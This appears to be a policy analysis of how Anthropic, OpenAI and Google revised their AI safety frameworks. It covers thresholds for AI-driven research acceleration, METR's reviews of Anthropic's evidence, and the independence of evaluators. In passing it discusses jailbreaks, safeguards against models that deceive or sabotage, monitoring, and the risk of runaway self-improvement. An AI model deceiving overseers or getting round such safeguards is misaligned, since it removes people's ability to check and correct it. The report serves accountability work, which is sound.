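Before Anthropic reached ASL-3, some of its staff defended the policy by pointing to what would happen afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, the researcher Evan Hubinger, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger cited Anthropic's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level.

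In the changelog for version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recorded that it had decided not to keep its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On its public update page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor and listed three changes, but not this one. Seven weeks after that version, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

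Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities develop at different times, so a single next level makes little sense. A model may become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. The company promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its point about how abilities develop is fair, but this commitment is weaker than promising to have the next tests ready.

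Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service, from the threats the standard covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

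Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It reasoned that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is sound if a thief keeps the weights, but weaker if the thief publishes them, because anyone could then run the model without its filters.

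The date alone is modest evidence of a motive. Anthropic released new models on six dates in 2025, so a revision on a random day that year had about a 13% chance (48 days out of 365) of falling within the eight days before a release. The subject of the change is stronger evidence, because Anthropic narrowed the standard it was about to apply for the first time. But Anthropic applied ASL-3 to the new model as a precaution, without being sure that it needed to, which counts against such a motive. The most important question is whether the company could have met the old standard on 22 May.

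### The pledge and the clauses about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards will keep risks below acceptable levels. *Version 2.2* (2025) repeats this commitment, and *Version 3.0* (2026) omits it.

The pledge always had an exception for the conduct of rivals, and Anthropic widened it over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the change. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0 let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards,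 and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In version 3.0 Anthropic reversed the starting point. It promises to delay a model past the AI research threshold in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
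- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has a model past the threshold, a rival is perhaps six months behind, and outsiders don't know how good the rival's safeguards are. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards only if the rival's were not equivalent, so this uncertainty was a reason for Anthropic to keep its safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, neither promise applies when there is such uncertainty, so Anthropic may go ahead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

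Google and OpenAI added clauses about rivals within six months of Anthropic's version 2.0. Google wrote in February 2025 that its use of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached more conditions. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Because all three companies have such clauses, a mistaken belief that one has become careless could lead the others to relax their safeguards.

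### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed this threshold more often than any other, and its models have come closest to it in the period of the changes.

| Version | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
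| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI gave significant help |

Anthropic removed the lower level in version 3.0 of its policy, two weeks after ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that level, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun writing similar reports voluntarily, so it is less likely that it removed the level to avoid that work. But the removal did spare it from having to say that a model had crossed the level.

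In version 3.0, "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. That is probably the harder condition to meet, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. Anthropic also added a second way for a model to cross the threshold, by replacing the company's research staff.

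In version 3.1, Anthropic dropped its version 3.0 promise that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weaknesses in its risk reports, and promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The policy's changelog mentioned a change in how the company uses feedback, but the update page covered only the research threshold, the company's freedom to pause, and smaller edits for style and clarity.

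The July rewording in version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year at its fastest before AI helped, and would now have slowed to 5 without AI, but AI tools are keeping it at 10. This meets the main condition in version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5, but under version 3.4 progress would also have to reach 20, twice its earlier peak. Anthropic also lengthened the comparison, so the earlier pace must have lasted over at least three generations of models. Finally, it changed the test of whether the trend "could" lead to still faster progress to whether this "seems likely".

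Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If AI is only making up for a slowdown, progress may stay steady, which is a good reason to require more evidence of runaway improvement. But in the example, AI already accounts for half of all progress. People could lose track of research done by AI even if the overall pace never rises, and some of the threshold's safeguards, such as complete records of AI development, also address that danger.

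Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Its promises to delay cover such models, which can make outside review compulsory. Wording that makes the threshold harder to reach therefore postpones these duties too.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, which the company had reworded a week before. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid an awkward announcement, the delay lasted only four months, until the November determination that Zinner reported, though the August risk report came out during that time. Anthropic disclosed the rewording in a section near the front of its *Risk Report* (2026).

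Anthropic's May 2026 rewording of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one is wider because it includes weapons comparable to COVID-19, but it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process of design and use. A model that gives strong but incomplete help with an extremely destructive weapon could therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, while a model that fully replaces the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

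### Persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google

OpenAI's 2023 framework treated persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. It defined the Critical level as the ability to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated several models Medium for persuasion. In February 2025 it kept the model behind its deep research tool out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion, so the category had begun to affect its products.

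Two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. The company now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This approach has some merit, since persuasion does its damage gradually and testers struggle to measure it. The next day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test specially trained versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

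By contrast, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies could read the same research, so knowledge of the danger alone cannot explain why one dropped the category and the other added it. Their different definitions of severe harm may explain part of the difference.

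### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the highest of RAND's security levels was not currently possible. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels in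 a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued for reform on the grounds that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Critics complain of the same conflict of interest. The argument implies that Anthropic had this incentive when it made its determinations before February 2026.

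Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that the biggest change was dropping the implied commitment to pause alone. He wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

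Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options when it could not provide adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind, which it thought would make the world less safe. It could keep the pledge and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and disclose more, which Williams and Freund preferred. They noted that Anthropic had kept all of its existing safeguards and weakened only its plans for future ones.

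They still objected that a pause would have been a believable warning to other companies and governments, whereas a report of high risk published alongside a new release would attract less attention. They also said that Anthropic had let people think the pledge was firmer than it was. In their view, it could have made promises that placed little burden on it and did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. They wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" without more outside checks.

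Mowshowitz agreed that an open change was better than a quiet one just before a release. He complained that in the years before, Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to answer critics. He thought people who had relied on those commitments were entitled to hold the company to account. He proposed that Anthropic now say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the risk reports but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm.

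Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He thought version 3.0 was a better policy, but said that he and many colleagues had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they should have. He recalled that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic later published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the old pledge still on the first page. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the rewrite only "very recently", but outsiders still relied on the pledge for more than a year after people inside the company had begun to consider replacing it.

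### Did self-interest move the thresholds?

The changes that tightened Anthropic's policy mostly added disclosure requirements or thresholds that its models were not close to crossing. Several of the changes that loosened the policy removed or weakened requirements that were about to take effect. The company dropped its promise of early tests for the next level shortly before it reached ASL-3, narrowed the security standard days before applying it, and removed the lower research threshold when it was becoming difficult to show that its models had not crossed it. One would expect this pattern if self-interest had shaped the revisions.

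Companies may also change a threshold just before a release because its early wording was unworkable. People rarely find the faults in a rule until they apply it, and a company first applies a threshold when a model comes near it. The timing of a change is therefore weak evidence of whether the company was serving its own interests or fixing a faulty rule. The direction of the change is better evidence, because fixing a vague threshold can make it either easier or harder to cross, while self-interest favors making it harder. Anthropic made the route through faster progress more demanding in both version 3.1 and version 3.4. However, two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and version 3.1 also added a second route.

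Better knowledge explains some of the revisions well. Anthropic learned that self-replication at the level it had described was less dangerous than it had assumed, and Google covered more dangers as researchers studied them. Better knowledge is a weaker explanation when a company cites no new finding. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks in version 3.0 without explaining why, though they guessed that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to lead to catastrophe.

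A company's concern about competition is hard to separate from self-interest. A company that fears losing customers and one that fears leaving the lead to somebody reckless will both refuse to stop alone, and both will want a clause about rivals. They should behave differently when safety does not slow them down relative to rivals. A company worried mainly about reckless competitors should press hard for laws that bind everyone and readily accept checks on itself that impose little burden. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Williams and Freund thought its lobbying fell short of what its own argument called for, and it did not adopt the low-burden promises they suggested. In April 2026, however, it accepted a further check on itself by giving the Trust more power over outside reviews, though no rival's conduct had forced it to.

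Voluntary restraint at a significant cost would be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". As of 5 December, the pause had lasted five days, too short to meet Mowshowitz's test. It is also narrower than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, which covered training as well as release, because a company can still use unreleased models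 to build better ones.

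## How a company decides whether its own threshold is crossed

Companies have plenty of discretion in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they don't change the threshold's wording. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its lower threshold for AI research had been unchanged for ten months. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This threshold is more concrete than most, since Anthropic employs such researchers and knows what their work involves. But Anthropic had no test that could establish whether the model could do all of that work, so it asked its staff.

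### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had automated tests of research skill, but its models scored so close to the maximum on most of them that those tests could no longer distinguish a good assistant from a replacement for a researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher.

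Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with them by direct message. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and left the objection out of its updated review.

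The answer options were a bigger problem, because an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% both had to choose "under 50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. In the invented example of a $200 million delay, declaring a crossing was better for the company if the chance was above 20%, and better for society if it was above 2%. Answers of "under 50%" can't show whether the chance was above either figure. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

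METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents could see from the title which safety level was at stake, and from the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The respondents were also employees, with the usual stakes in a launch.

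The follow-ups were skewed in a similar way, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more danger. Some people misread any survey question, and their mistakes can overstate or understate the danger. Checking only the alarming answers corrects only the overstatements. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

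More broadly, METR doubted that employees can judge such things well, because of its own experience with controlled trials. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic speed-up, because AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

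METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic did not have those months of public use as evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement is stronger support for Anthropic's conclusion than for how Anthropic reached it.

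It is sensible to ask the people who use a model every day once no useful tests remain. But better answer options, neutral wording and follow-ups with everyone would have taken Anthropic almost no effort, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving them out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic had replaced that threshold with the harder one it reworded in July. Its models cross the new threshold if they become able to replace the company's whole research staff or if they dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic's new Risk Report covered the models it was using on 15 July. These included "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best public one and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

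To judge whether its models could replace its staff, Anthropic used a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic itself estimated that a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. It had also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This keeps the test hard enough to be useful, but it means that Model 2's score is not the share of ordinary research problems it could handle. Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed that Claude could not yet replace the staff, and the gap between 62.8% and 85% was wide enough that a somewhat different mark would not have changed the conclusion.

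The verdict on acceleration was much closer. In its published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

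A speed-up of 1.97 is 1.5% short of 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that finely. Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess, and the company's belief that the estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But a member of the public would have taken the sentence to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) did note that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated, but readers could not tell from this how close the central estimate was to 2.

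METR had seen the private version and much other unpublished data when it judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Its disagreement with the public statement was therefore mostly about how to describe an uncertain result.

### What has to double

The acceleration part of the threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns how fast models improve overall, or the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". Since July, meeting this part has required a rate double both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before that help.

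In its August statement, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with the speed it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That wording is about research rather than overall capability, and it leaves out the comparison with the fastest earlier pace.

In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold. A year at double the rate of progress would have four threefold gains instead of two. If computing power still provides only one of them, better algorithms must provide the other three. Research on algorithms therefore has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

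Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of research with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. The figure today may be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

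The table applies this model to METR's figure of 1.97, depending on what the figure measured.

| What had become 1.97 times as fast | Overall progress compared with a normal year |
|---|---|
| The work of individual researchers | 1.2 times |
| Research on algorithms | 1.5 times |
| Improvement in the models overall | 1.97 times |

The model is rough. It implies that researchers working four times as fast would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of 1.75. Still, a figure of 1.97 could mean that Anthropic was on the edge of its threshold or far below it.

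The private estimate seems to have been about something close to overall progress. It probably did not measure individual researchers' output, because that had probably already more than doubled. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must by then have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. METR's own view that a crossing was plausible also supports this reading of the estimate.

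Anthropic also measured overall capability more directly, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Mowshowitz notes that the Opus models were on the earlier trend line and that Mythos was several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos. The threshold covers only acceleration caused by automation, so this belief supported Anthropic's judgment that it was below the threshold. Outsiders had little means of checking whether the belief was correct.

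### METR's estimate for October

METR's separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered Anthropic's progress up to that month. It included internal models newer than those of July, so its results cannot show whether the July models had crossed the threshold. The evaluators warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

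The main public number comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

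The choice of models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in one system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, and about 1.7 times in another. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic can see the internal models long before anyone else, so it is the first to know whether that argument looks right.

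METR also drew on interviews and other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by three times. AP (2026) reported development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which fairly summarizes the central judgment but omits the range.

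This estimate is much closer to what the threshold measures than the August statement was, because it concerns the models' capability. It still doesn't match exactly, since METR compared the new pace with a whole earlier period rather than with the fastest sustained stretch before AI gave significant help. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow spell before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

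Comparing actual progress with what it would have been without AI could also count against finding that the threshold was crossed. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit, progress without AI would have been 1.2 units. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), short of the required doubling. The ratio would be higher if progress without AI would have slowed because the easy ideas had already been found.

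Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra summarised the threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. By that definition, METR's central judgment comes close to showing that Anthropic crossed it. The case is weaker when progress is also compared with progress without AI.

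In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, that would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, enough to cross the threshold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its trial with software developers is a good reason to do so.

After METR published, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, the company determined that it had met the threshold.

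Under the policy, Anthropic can either "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, and the policy does not state how soon an expected doubling must arrive. The November determination relied on whether Anthropic expected its next models to double the pace, a question the company could already have asked in August.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's promises to delay apply to models that have crossed the threshold, so if the company has met it but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that some of those promises do not yet apply.

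### How sure a company has to be

People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they may require different degrees of certainty. The table is based on the assumption that each estimate measures exactly what the threshold describes.

| Estimate | Declare if the best guess is at least 2 | Declare unless the evidence rules out 2 | Declare only if confident of at least 2 |
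|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private estimate for July: just below 2, more than 2 plausible | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| METR's index estimate for October: 1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| METR staff's overall judgment for October: about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | On the line | Crossed | Not crossed |

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its policy required a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. This is a version of the rule in the third column, which treats doubt as a reason for declaring the threshold crossed. But the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey was "under 50%", so the survey could only show whether people thought the model had probably crossed the threshold, which is evidence suited to a more lenient rule.

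Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. The policy gives no probability, and the required certainty varies within the definition. Automation need only be a "plausible" cause of the doubling, but further acceleration has to seem "likely". Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself, and most readers would take expecting it to mean considering it more likely than not. On that reading, the August verdict followed from an estimate just below 2, and METR's view that a crossing was plausible did not contradict the verdict.

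Anthropic's account of the threshold's purpose favours a more cautious rule than waiting until a crossing is more likely than not. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a doubling is "a potential early warning". The outcome Anthropic considers most relevant to its decisions is a year in which AI research feeds on itself and the combined gain from computing power and algorithms is between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. In its illustration of a normal year, the gain is ninefold. Waiting that long gives up some of the time before the danger is certain, when a warning is most useful.

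Under the cautious rule, the public may learn little from a declaration. With estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, a company might be unable to rule out a crossing for a year or more before one happened. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its probability of a crossing along with its verdict. Anthropic's private wording in August came close to stating such a probability, and publishing it would have revealed little about how the company trains its models.

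### Crossings declared as a precaution

Companies have sometimes applied the cautious rule against their own immediate interests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help novices with weapons, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level below which the risk would be acceptable, but it thought 2.5 was too close to that level to rule out unacceptable risk. In 2026 the result was 1.97 against a limit of 2, which is much closer, and Anthropic reported that it was below the limit.

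OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the model as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It released the model with the safeguards required for a High rating.

The evidence remained uncertain afterwards. The Guardian's *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (2026) cited an AI safety review in reporting that some studies had found AI substantially more helpful for weapons development than browsing the internet, but that researchers still had to confirm those results. A company that wanted to wait could have used this uncertainty as an excuse.

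Anthropic and OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making their cautious declarations, since each had its safeguards ready and still released its model. The simple model of a company's incentives predicts more declarations in such cases. But the two companies may equally have prepared the safeguards because they took the danger seriously, and then had no reason not to declare.

Anthropic did not apply the same caution to novel weapons. In its August 2026 report, it acknowledged that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but concluded that the models did not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Before the rewording in May, the threshold concerned significant help.

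OpenAI gave up more in its decision on GPT-6 Astra, because it paused some work and held back its largest planned training run while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical for cybersecurity. Under its framework, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified the safeguards, but it allowed work that met its new controls to continue. This satisfies the framework if the new controls count as the specified safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided that they did.

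Even so, Astra is the best evidence against the view that companies will always find a way to conclude that their thresholds haven't been crossed. OpenAI applied its highest rating to its flagship and gave up some research time before it was sure.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

After a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it still has discretion in deciding what its framework requires next. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI then failed to follow its own framework and so violated California's Senate Bill 53.

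The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which protect people from a model that deceives them or sabotages their work on its own. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring these safeguards for any model that was rated High for cybersecurity and that the company used widely, and said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. OpenAI judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

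OpenAI's reading is possible and makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own. But the framework listed long-range autonomy as a subject for further research and set no High level for it. OpenAI's defence therefore depended on a second judgment, about an ability for which it had published no threshold. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has written, so if regulators accept a company's own reading of ambiguous passages, the company can reduce its legal risk by writing vaguely.

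## Money and personal ties between evaluators and companies

METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic gives METR free use of AI models and competes with it for researchers. An outside evaluator can correct a company's reading of its own evidence only if it can risk annoying the company. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with the firms they audit, and regulators have written detailed rules about the ties an auditor may have. Those rules don't bind AI evaluators, but they are a useful standard for judging evaluators' ties to AI companies.

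### Ties that auditors may and may not have

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, does not consider an auditor independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The table lists more specific rules from the SEC and the accounting profession beside the ties an AI evaluator can have. The 15% rule comes from the international ethics code for accountants, and the others are American.

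| Tie | Danger | Rule for financial auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A harsh verdict may cost the evaluator its contract | Allowed, unless the fee depends on the result |
| Repeat business | The evaluator wants the company to invite it back | Allowed, but the lead partner must step aside after five years |
| Dependence on one client | Losing the client could ruin the evaluator | Extra checks if a listed client supplies over 15% of fees for two years; the firm must normally resign after five |
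| Free products | The evaluator would otherwise have to pay | Gifts must be trivial |
| Other sales to the same client | The evaluator has more to lose, or must judge its own work | Many services banned, including designing financial computer systems |
| Joint business | The evaluator profits when the client sells more | Banned |
| Shares in the evaluator, or a planned purchase of it | The company becomes an owner | Banned once the client holds shares or has agreed to buy them |
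| Donors who own company shares | Bad news for the company shrinks the donors' funds | No close equivalent |
| Job talks | The evaluator's staff want to impress the company | Staff must report the talks and leave the audit |
| Staff who came from the client | They may judge their own past work | They may not audit any period when they worked there |
| Marriage and family | A verdict can hurt a relative | A spouse's shares or a close relative's seat on the client's board can disqualify the firm |
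| Friendship and shared premises | A harsh verdict has a social cost | No specific ban, but the general test applies |

A company pays its own financial auditor, so a fee alone would not disqualify an AI evaluator under these rules. The accountants' 15% rule would be much harder to satisfy. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from those five companies would get 20% of its income from each. There are too few frontier developers for an evaluator to rely on their fees alone and still satisfy the rule.

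### Who pays whom

| Evaluator | Who pays for its work on AI companies | Other commercial ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Free model use from AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Generally the companies it tests | Sells monitoring software |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Sells services that use Anthropic's models |
| Goodfire | Unclear | Anthropic invested in it; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
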